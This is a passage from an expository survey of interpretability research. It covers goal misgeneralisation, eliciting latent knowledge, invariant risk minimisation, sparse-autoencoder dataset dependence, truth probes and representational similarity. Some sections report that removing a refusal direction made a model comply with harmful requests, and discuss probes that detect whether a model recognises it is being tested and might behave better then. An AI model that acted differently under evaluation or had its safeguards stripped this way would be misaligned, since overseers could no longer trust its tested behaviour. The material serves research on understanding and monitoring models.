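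The 2% of cracks on A's walls would teach A the difference only if its labels or measurements penalised it for treating cracks as shadows, and if the two looked different in its photographs. The coin experiment behind the 2% result met both conditions, because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward and the coin is plainly visible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* similarly divides the training levels of a game where a mouse should collect cheese and a dish serves as the proxy. Some levels distinguish collecting the cheese from collecting the dish, and others give no training signal in favour of either.

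Later measurements show why a test also needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent in *CoinRun* levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The agent was mostly running into coins on its way, though its score alone might look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues then used a method that proposes two possible goals based on the new levels, without using rewards from them. After a person chose between the goals, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary and was tested on a single game, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

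### Diversity and interpretable features

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the features inside a CoinRun agent. In one middle layer, they found features that seemed to detect coins, enemies and buzzsaws. These features seemed to represent objects, and the game randomises how objects are arranged. This led to their diversity hypothesis. They expected a network to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if its training data varied enough at that level, and usually not otherwise.

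Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. With 100 levels, the agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%. The judgements were noisy, with individual ratings for the 100-level agents ranging from 3.75% to 52.5%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

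A year later, Langosco and colleagues showed that this kind of diversity isn't enough. Diversity helps to separate two properties only if it makes them vary independently, and although their levels also varied in layout, the coin stayed at the end. Hilton and colleagues had found that the apparent coin feature contributed to their agent's estimate of future reward, whereas the coin had no discernible effect on the estimates of the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied. These were different agents, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a feature that looks like a coin detector on ordinary levels might detect coins only in their usual surroundings, or might have little effect on where the agent goes.

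### A sensor that nobody tampered with

The same problem arises when people can check a network's reports only through a sensor. The Alignment Research Center called it "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In its main example, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and people train a network to report whether the diamond is still there.

Suppose nobody tampers with the camera in any of 10,000 training examples. A reporter that answers according to whether the diamond is in the vault gets every answer right, and so does one that answers according to whether the camera shows a diamond. If a thief then takes the diamond and tapes a picture of it over the lens, only the first reporter gives the right answer. On A's walls, a careful researcher could at least examine the 2% of cracks. Here the two reporters agree on every training example, so collecting more of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish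 them.

Training could include correctly labeled examples of thefts staged with a doctored camera. A reporter that relies on the camera would then make mistakes in training. But a reporter that predicts what the labelers would conclude from all their evidence would still agree with an accurate reporter whenever the labelers were right. The two would differ only when someone fooled the labelers as well, and people can't knowingly include such cases in the training data. Probes that aim to detect whether a model treats a statement as true have a similar problem.

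### What several environments add

Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of lines from A's and B's walls, and edges are soft for 90% of shadows and 10% of cracks in both places. Judging by the edges is right 90% of the time, while calling every line a shadow is right only half the time. Training therefore favors learning a distinction that a network trained only on A's walls could do without.

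Training a network on a mix of both environments doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything about how shadows differ from cracks, because it may find a shortcut. If A's walls are brick and B's are concrete, the network can answer "shadow" on brick and "crack" on concrete, and label 98% of the lines correctly.

Comparing several environments also helps identify what a network's existing feature represents. A's line feature mostly occurs with shadows on A's walls and with cracks on B's, but it occurs with thin dark lines on both. "Thin dark line" therefore describes what the feature tracks better than "shadow", which fits only in A's own environment.

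### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned the search for stable relationships into a training objective. Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an input into a representation, and let w be the part that makes a prediction from that representation. Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the average loss in environment e. Ordinary training minimises the total loss, ΣₑRᵉ(w∘Φ). Invariant risk minimisation does the same under an extra condition:

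minimise ΣₑRᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where, for every training environment e, no other predictor v gives a lower loss Rᵉ(v∘Φ).

The same way of using the representation must be best in every training environment. This is difficult to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty instead. It fixes w at 1 and minimises Σₑ[Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], where λ sets the weight of the penalty and ∇ is the slope of the loss as w changes, measured at w = 1. The slope is zero when slightly scaling the network's output up or down wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment.

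"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on Coloured MNIST, a coloured version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 formed one class and 5 to 9 the other, and 25% of the labels were then switched at random. A classifier that recognised every digit's shape perfectly would therefore match the label only 75% of the time. Each digit was also coloured red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

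| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone, by design | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, at best | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training relied heavily on colour because colour predicted the labels better than shape did. The extra condition rules out colour because the best prediction from colour differs between the two training environments, with 80% confidence in one and 90% in the other, while the best prediction from shape is 75% confident in both. The method used no advance information about which property was colour, yet its accuracy came fairly close to that of the network trained only on grey digits.

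In the wall example, the method's result depends on which environments a researcher chooses. The wall's material satisfies the condition because brick appears only in A's environment and concrete only in B's, so the best prediction from material is the same rule in both: a shadow has probability 0.98 on brick and 0.02 on concrete. The edges alone don't satisfy it, because a hard-edged line is a shadow 84% of the time on A's walls and only about 0.2% of the time on B's. The method would therefore accept the material, which is a shortcut, and reject the edges, which depend on what caused the line. Including brick and concrete walls in both environments would reveal that the material is a shortcut, but the edges would still fail the condition as long as the proportions of shadows and cracks differed between the environments.

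In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can rely on unstable properties unless there are more training environments than dimensions along which those properties vary. They also showed that, with nonlinear networks, it can fail badly when the new environment differs enough from the training ones. The same year, Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version of the method can miss the stable relationship even in simple problems modelled on Coloured MNIST, and can do worse than ordinary training.

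Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped to develop the method, compared a range of generalisation methods on image data. The methods hardly beat the baseline, according to Armstrong and colleagues' summary of the results. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but they didn't test this. Looking for relationships that hold across environments is still useful for examining features, even though training a network to find them has proved unreliable.

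### What identifiability theorems assume and deliver

Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering the separate variables that produced the data, such as whether there was a shadow and whether there was a crack. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines it, perhaps apart from some harmless ambiguity.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* summarises the usual assumptions. Some variables c produce each observation x through an unknown process g, so x = g(c), and x determines c. The data must also have some structure that separates the variables, which can come from interventions that change some of them or from natural variation across times or environments. Researchers can also add restrictions, such as requiring that only a few variables change at once. Under suitable assumptions of this kind, a theorem guarantees that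 any solution meeting the method's requirements recovers c, typically up to order and scale. One recovered number would follow shadows and another would follow cracks, but researchers would still have to work out which was which.

Without such structure, a good fit isn't enough. Suppose a network's activations are h = s·d₁ + k·d₂, where s is the strength of a shadow, k is the strength of a crack, and d₁ and d₂ are two directions. Exactly the same activations are also

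h = (s + k)·(d₁ + d₂)/2 + (s − k)·(d₁ − d₂)/2.

The same photographs can be described with one feature for shadows and another for cracks, or with one feature for their total strength and another for the difference. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor descriptions with few active features. For a photograph with a shadow and no crack, the first description needs one active feature and the second needs two. When both appear at equal strength, the difference is zero, so the second description needs only the total, while the first needs two features. An autoencoder trained on walls where shadows and cracks always appeared together at equal strength would therefore tend to find a single combined feature.

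The 2026 paper applies this lesson to interpretability. It describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in some unknown concepts. The method can recover sentiment separately from topic if a text's sentiment sometimes changes without its topic and other changes are varied enough, but not if sentiment and topic always change together. The paper compares this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which takes a magnet because the two look and weigh the same. A cue-conflict test can likewise reveal a difference by supplying variation that the training data lacked.

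How much ambiguity matters depends on the task. According to the same paper, a researcher who only wants to sort inputs into two classes can use a representation that mixes the variables, as long as a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering a model's behaviour may require only a group of directions that together carry a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variable. The paper also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method supported, though this partly depends on how one reads words such as "encodes".

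None of this shows that a particular language model meets any theorem's assumptions. In interpretability, nobody has a list of the true variables, so the paper treats the theorems as describing which distinctions a researcher can recover with the available data and interventions. The theorems are most useful for identifying what data or assumptions are missing. If a method can't separate shadows from cracks, the researcher needs photographs in which they vary separately, or a further assumption that can be justified.

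### A sign common to every environment

Suppose a feature passes all these tests, responding to shadows but not to cracks, on brick and on concrete, with and without a cable in the frame. Something in the pixels must distinguish shadows from cracks, such as a particular kind of soft edge. If shadows have that kind of edge in every environment, "shadow" and "dark line with that kind of edge" describe the feature's responses equally well.

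The researcher could paint a soft-edged line on a wall. If the feature responds, it tracks more than shadows, though someone could still argue that it represents shadows and misrepresents the paint as one. If the feature doesn't respond, the painted line must have produced different pixels from a shadow, and she can add that difference to the description of the sign. Some description of the pixels will always match the feature's responses, so a cue-conflict test can rule out a particular proximal content, such as "thin dark line", but not all of them.

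The identifiability theorems don't solve this problem either. They assume that we can work backwards from x to c, which means that the pixels determine whether there is a shadow. A variable for shadows and a variable for the corresponding pattern of pixels then have the same value in every photograph, so recovering one also recovers the other. To decide which one the feature represents, a researcher has to solve the distality problem, and adding another environment of the same kind won't do that.

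## Following one feature across languages, media and subject matter

Language models learn from encyclopedias, novels, conversations and code, often in dozens of languages, and some also learn from images. A researcher who labels a feature usually looks at inputs from only one or two of these sources. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to show how misleading this can be.

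*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT. Within one text collection, a neuron's top sentences often had something simple in common, which looked like the concept the neuron encoded. But with sentences from another collection, the same neuron could seem to encode a different, equally simple concept. The paper reports an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four collections. It also reports that linear combinations of neurons produce the same illusion, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't avoid it.

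The paper attributes this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that each common text collection covers only a small part of the sentences that English allows. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 when a sentence mentions a year and by 2 when it contains quoted speech. In an encyclopedia, where speech is rare, nearly all the sentences that activate it most would mention years, while in a novel nearly all of them would contain speech. A researcher who had just one of these collections would give the neuron a label that described only half of what it responds to.

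### How much an autoencoder depends on its data

The choice of text can also affect a label through the sparse autoencoder, because a researcher has to train it on activations from some collection of text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They used 400 million tokens for each, taken from web text for one and from conversations with chatbots for the other.

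Kissane and colleagues tested whether the web-text and chat dictionaries each contained the model's refusal direction, which they found by averaging the activations for 64 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. The chat feature was mostly active at the end of harmful requests. The closest web-text feature was often active on words like "bomb", wherever they appeared, and they thought it represented references to harm in general. They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

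General measures of quality barely reflected this. On conversations, the chat autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variation in the model's activations and the web-text one for 75%. A researcher with only the web-text autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no feature for refusal, yet removing the direction of the refusal feature found by the chat autoencoder made the model comply with many harmful requests.

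Two dictionaries can also differ by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only an autoencoder's random starting values, and in one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B only 30% of the features reappeared. A study comparing dictionaries from English and French text therefore also needs to compare two dictionaries from English text. Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each collection, but the difference between one feature and more than 32 is probably too large to be due to chance.

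*FaithfulSAE* (2025) suggests training autoencoders on text the model has generated, so that the dictionary reflects the model more than someone's choice of documents. This may reduce dependence on outside datasets, but the generated text is still only a sample and may lack concepts the model rarely writes about.

### Testing one feature on two sources

Suppose a researcher is studying the hypothetical network C, which learned from A's photographs of brick walls and B's photographs of concrete ones. She suspects that one of C's features represents shadows on both. She can start by collecting photographs from each source across the feature's whole range of activation. Looking only at the strongest examples would repeat the mistake with BERT, and the weak ones may show that the feature also responds a little to stains or pencil lines. She can also sample the same ranges from both sources to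 check whether an activation of 0.4, for example, goes with the same kind of picture on brick as on concrete.

She can then train a probe to detect shadows on brick and test it on concrete, and vice versa. She can also compare the two probes' directions, w₁ and w₂, usually by their cosine similarity, w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖‖w₂‖), which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. As with dictionaries, she needs a baseline from probes trained on different samples of the same source.

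Finally, she can add the direction she found on brick to C's activations while C processes a photograph of concrete, and check whether C's outputs change as they do on brick. She should compare the effect with that of the direction she found on concrete. She should also compare it with that of a random direction of the same length, because any large enough change to a network's activations will disturb its output.

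### 95% on one source and 70% on the other

Suppose she tests C on 500 shadows and 500 cracks from each source. The probe she trained on brick correctly classifies 95% of new photographs of brick but only 70% of photographs of concrete. C may represent shadows differently on the two materials, but other explanations would produce the same figures.

Concrete may raise or lower the probe's score for every photograph. Suppose that on brick, the scores for shadows are centred 1.645 standard deviations above the probe's threshold and the scores for cracks are centred equally far below it. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the probe is 95% accurate. If all the scores on concrete are 1.9 standard deviations higher, the probe is right about almost every shadow but only about 40% of the cracks, for an average of 70%. The probe's direction still separates the two groups as well as before,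 and a new threshold restores the 95% accuracy.

The probe may also have learned to detect something that often appears with shadows. If a cable is visible in 95% of the photographs of shadows on brick and 5% of those of cracks, a probe that detects only cables is 95% accurate. If those rates are 70% and 30% on concrete, its accuracy there is 70%. C may have a good shadow feature that the probe doesn't use. To check, she can run a cue-conflict test, using photographs of cracks with cables and shadows without them.

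Or C could represent shadows on both materials along different directions, with the same content but different vehicles. Suppose the best direction on concrete would also be 95% accurate, and that the activations scatter equally in all directions. Reading them along a direction with cosine similarity c to the best one multiplies the gap between shadows and cracks by c. Accuracies of 95% and 70% correspond to 1.645 and 0.524 standard deviations on either side of the threshold, so c = 0.524 / 1.645, or about 0.32. A direction more than 70 degrees from the best one can therefore still be much more accurate than guessing.

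The last possibility is that the content differs, because C may have learned to estimate the light's direction on brick and structural damage on concrete. It would then separate shadows from everything else on brick, but on concrete it would separate damage from everything else and might group shadows with harmless surface cracks. The two distinctions overlap enough for a probe to transfer partially.

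| Explanation | A new probe trained on concrete | The brick probe when a cable misleads | Adding the brick direction on concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shift by a constant | Same direction, new threshold | No worse than usual | Same effect as on brick |
| The probe read a cue | Likely to find another direction | Nearly always wrong | Changes whatever depends on cables |
| Same content, other vehicle | Accurate, in another direction | No worse than usual | Weaker effect than on brick, while the concrete direction has the full effect |
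| Different content | In another direction, and may confuse shadows with harmless cracks | No worse than usual | The brick and concrete directions change different outputs |

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a feature in the language model Gemma 2 that indicates whether a question is answerable. They trained probes on SQuAD, a collection of passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were about 90% accurate and the best autoencoder features were about 80% accurate.

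Transfer to other collections was erratic. The probes and several of the features did well on equations, where a question was unanswerable if it used a variable that had no value. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about passages, and the probes did badly on questions about people's ages, which counted as answerable if the person was a celebrity the model might know. At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for three of these collections, but a search on SQuAD didn't select those features.

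This could be the same content in different vehicles, but "answerable" may be one word for several things. A question can be unanswerable because a passage doesn't contain the answer, because an equation is missing a value, or because the model has no information about Tania Scott, one of the invented people in the questions about ages. There may be no reason for the model to represent these cases alike. A failure to transfer is evidence that the model draws different distinctions only if the researcher's label marks a single distinction.

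### The same feature in several languages and in pictures

The most famous feature that spans languages and media is one that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that it responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions that don't name it, such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and to photographs of it.

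A feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would respond to all of these too, so Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated this feature. It activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge, though it might respond weakly to similar bridges. When they artificially raised its activation, the model began to bring up the bridge on any subject. When someone asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered with the Golden Gate Bridge.

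Beckmann and Queloz argue that such a feature gives the model a basic kind of conceptual understanding, because it connects many appearances of one thing. Training would produce the feature, they explain, because the information that a text is about a particular bridge helps predict its next words in any language. If distinguishing two bridges never improved the model's predictions, one feature would probably cover both.

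A feature's responses in several languages are weaker evidence when the languages share words. French texts also use the name "Golden Gate", so a feature that detected only those letters would respond in both English and French. Comparing languages with different scripts avoids this problem. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features were specific to each language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The researcher tried the same intervention on C. Here it worked across languages, as expected if the features play the same role in each.

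*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers built from autoencoder features transferred between languages. Because this evidence comes from classifiers, it supports a shared role less directly than the synonym experiment does.

Kempf and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the image-and-caption model CLIP on controlled mixtures of different kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They concluded that the model could succeed on a new kind only if it processed different kinds in partly the same way, using shared circuits and shared representations in its middle layers.

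Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for the part of an image network's activity that stays the same across styles. They used sets of pictures in which every scene appeared in many artistic styles and every style in many scenes. They trained a transformation to split the activations into a content block, a style block and a remainder, so that pictures of the same scene were close together in the content block and pictures in the same style were close together in the style block. They found that content and style occupied separate subspaces, although they involved many of the same neurons. Meaning and grammar separated similarly in language models, where the matched examples were paraphrases for meaning and sentences built on the same template for grammar.

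This helps explain why labels for single neurons are so unreliable across sources. A neuron that contributes to both subspaces will respond to certain scenes and to certain styles, so its strongest images will depend on which styles a collection contains. Saha and colleagues demonstrated the problem most clearly in small recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. They scored how selectively they could damage each of two tasks by removing part of the network's activity, with 0 meaning no selective effect. In one type of network, removing groups of neurons scored 0.00, while removing subspaces scored 0.37 if they were at right angles and 0.47 if they could be at other angles. For the image and language models, they judged the subspaces by which examples were close together in them. This shows how the information is arranged, but an intervention would still be needed to show that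 later layers use it in the same way for photographs and paintings.

### Truth in different subject matter

Many researchers have trained probes to tell whether a language model's activations come from a true statement or a false one. If a model has one feature for truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about arithmetic. A probe that worked on all kinds of statements might reveal when a model outputs a statement that it represents as false.

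Early probes failed on much smaller changes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained their probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negated statements to a collection of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

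Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced how such probes perform from layer to layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random true statement higher than a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because they rated almost every false sentence above almost every true one.

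A simple model of the activations, which Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, explains how a probe can be so consistently wrong. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The activations are then roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that depends on negation. In training sentences without "not", p is always +1, so the probe learns the sum t_G + t_P. For a sentence with "not", the part of its score that depends on truth is τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P), which equals τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If t_P is the longer of the two, true sentences get lower scores than false ones.

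The measurements fit this model well. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant, and probes trained on sentences without "not" began to work on sentences containing it.

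In these sentences, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country that the sentence names. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and has no "not", and "Paris is not in France", which is false and has one. The early probe may therefore have detected whether the city is in the country rather than whether the sentence is true, since the two are indistinguishable on sentences without "not".

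The layer at which probes became accurate also depended on subject matter. Probes for simple facts became accurate in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for statements that required counting several cities became accurate much later. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the directions, and could improve transfer to tasks that depend on recalling facts. A failure to transfer at one layer with one kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a common representation of truth.

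*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that truth has no universal geometry and that probes fail to transfer between tasks because their directions differ. Its probes transferred well among three collections of factual questions, but most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5. The more similar two probes' directions were, the better the probes worked on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59.

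Those figures allow a milder interpretation. A correlation of 0.59 means that similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer, and it doesn't establish a cause. Two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance, though well short of identity, and by the calculation for C it could lower accuracy from 95% to about 70%.

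*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) even found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions and tested on the rest. This is possibly because the simple statements offered fewer accompanying cues to learn. This paper and *The Geometries of Truth* may also have studied different things. Poulis and colleagues distinguish probes for the truth of a statement in the input from probes for the correctness of the model's own answer, and *The Geometries of Truth* used the second kind.

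### Being tested, or reading something that looks like a test

Developers test models before releasing them, and a model that recognised a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Several teams have therefore trained probes to distinguish a model's activations during evaluation from those during ordinary use. Evaluation prompts often come from benchmarks with a rigid format, such as multiple-choice questions, while users write more freely, so a probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the format.

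Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts independently. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched for length. Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a collection of test dialogues as conversational evaluation prompts. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as evaluation, at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

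| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe, so it wasn't responding to style in general.

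The probe trained on all four kinds looks much better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying context. But its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. An opening line from a dialogue may contain nothing to suggest a test, so perfect accuracy on those lines could mean the probe learned to recognise the collection they came from. Testing the probe on conversational evaluation prompts from a new collection would help decide between these explanations.

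*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a different control, matching its prompts in style, length and topic. It builds its probe from only 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a user's request and once as part of a test, and then tries the probe on four unrelated collections. The matching removes many cues that a probe could learn by accident, but not the wording that makes a prompt an evaluation, such as a mention of a benchmark. The probe might therefore still detect mentions of tests.

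Even with an ideal control, it would be unclear what counts as the situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates signs of evaluation in the task from signs in the environment (the setting in which the model works). It uses records of the institute's staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code, which provide real tasks in a real setting. But some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, and the task alone could reasonably make a model suspect a test. A feature that responds to these tasks might represent evaluation, high stakes or an unusual request, and researchers can't tell which until models are given some high-stakes tasks in real use.

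### Whether shared content needs a uniform representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief-like representation. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: what a researcher reads from the representation should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
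- Uniformity: the representation should be the same across subjects, so that one way of reading it works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation in working out what to write, as it would on a belief.

Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's conditions that a representation carry information and that the system use it. Coherence and uniformity are additions for the case of belief, meant to deal with a problem that accuracy can't solve. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners". Coherence doesn't distinguish these either, because what most Westerners believe about the locations of cities is also fairly consistent.

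Uniformity in its strictest form is hard to satisfy. If a model marked truth along a single line in its activation space, but in opposite directions for cities and plants, Herrmann and Levinstein would say it lacked uniformity because the line would have to be read in two ways. They acknowledge weak evidence that current models fall short of uniformity, including an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which statements with and without "not" had different truth directions. The later results on layers and subject matter strengthen that evidence.

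Such a model may still represent the same thing in each subject. Suppose one direction, u, marks true statements about cities and another, v, marks true statements about sums. They are at right angles, and a probe trained on cities does no better than chance on sums. But the next layer adds the two activations together, and the model uses only the total in every task that depends on whether a statement is true. Then u and v make the same contribution to the same tasks. On Shea's or Millikan's theory, we would have good reason to give both the content "true", just as the words "true" and "vrai" have the same content despite sharing few letters.

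If u affected only the model's answers about geography and v only its answers about arithmetic, this reason would disappear, because "this city is in this country" and "this sum is right" would explain the model's behaviour just as well as "true". Whether u and v share content therefore depends more on how later layers use them than on the angle between them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several kinds of refusal and non-compliance had different directions, but that steering a model along any of them made it refuse more often, to a similar extent. We would expect this if the directions all represented the same thing, but also if they represented different reasons to refuse, such as danger and a lack of information. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to look at something other than how often the model refuses, such as the reasons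 it gives.

Requiring a single direction would also assume a lot about how networks represent things. As *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues, finding many features that are directions is not strong evidence that networks represent everything that way.

A uniform direction is also not enough for shared content. A direction that represented what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could be perfectly uniform and pass every transfer test that used settled facts, in every subject.

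Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect its form to change with better methods. If a theory predicted which layer and direction to read for each kind of statement, the theory as a whole could count as one way of reading the model. The model could then meet the requirement without having a single truth direction.

They have a strong practical reason for wanting uniformity. People want to know what a model represents as true about questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. Researchers have no labelled examples of such questions to train a probe on. If the model represents the answers along a separate direction, researchers have no obvious way to find it, even if it has exactly the same content as the direction for cities.

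## Comparing the overall geometry of two networks' representations

Cosine similarity can't compare a direction in network A with one in network B, because their activation spaces have no shared axes. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing representational geometry, the pattern of similarities among a network's responses to a set of inputs. The idea grew out of a philosophical dispute over whether different networks could have the same content.

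### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that an internal state of a network gets its content from its position among the network's other possible states. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) explains that, on this view, the relations among a trained network's states match relations among the things its task concerns, and the network's processing is sensitive to those relations. For example, a network that recognises colours might place its state for orange between its states for red and yellow, and that position would make the state represent orange.

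Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that a position is defined only within a space, and that different networks don't share one. A state has two coordinates in a layer with two units and three in a layer with three. Even if two layers have the same number of units, the first unit in one may respond to something quite different from the first unit in the other. Matching units by what they represent would assume the sameness of content that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore also argued that states in similar positions could still mean different things.

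Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the first objection in 2000 by comparing distances instead of positions. Two layers with different numbers of units share no coordinates, but each has a distance between its responses to any two inputs. Laakso and Cottrell measured this distance for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlated the two sets of distances.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks trained by backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce errors. All the networks learned the same categorisation task, but they had different numbers of hidden units, and some received the inputs in a different code. They still reached similar hidden representations. Laakso and Cottrell presented this as a rebuttal of Fodor and Lepore. The result shows that networks without a common space can be compared, but it doesn't answer the objection that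 similar positions could have different meanings, because every code represented the same items.

Later results were less uniform. Townsend extended the method to a wider range of networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent geometries, which also matched human judgements of how colours are related. Networks that categorised faces often arranged the categories differently from one another, sometimes in ways that didn't reflect how similar the faces would look to us. A network evidently doesn't need to learn one particular arrangement of faces to tell them apart.

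### Two scores and four photographs

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when comparing computational models with brain activity, because nobody could say which unit in a model corresponded to which channel of a brain recording. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method, usually called RSA, that works much like Laakso and Cottrell's. A researcher shows the same inputs to both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. The score can depend on which distance measure and type of correlation the researcher chooses.

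Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses similarities instead of distances. Let aᵢ be A's activations for input i after subtracting its average activations over all the inputs, and let bᵢ be the same for B. In the simplest version, the similarity between inputs i and j is Kᴬᵢⱼ = aᵢ·aⱼ in A and Kᴮᵢⱼ = bᵢ·bⱼ in B. The score is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᴬᵢⱼKᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ(Kᴬᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ(Kᴮᵢⱼ)²).

It is 1 when the two tables of similarities match, apart from an overall scale, and 0 when they have nothing in common.

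Suppose we show A and B the same four photographs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we examine a layer that has two units in A and three in B.

| Photograph | A's activations | B's activations |
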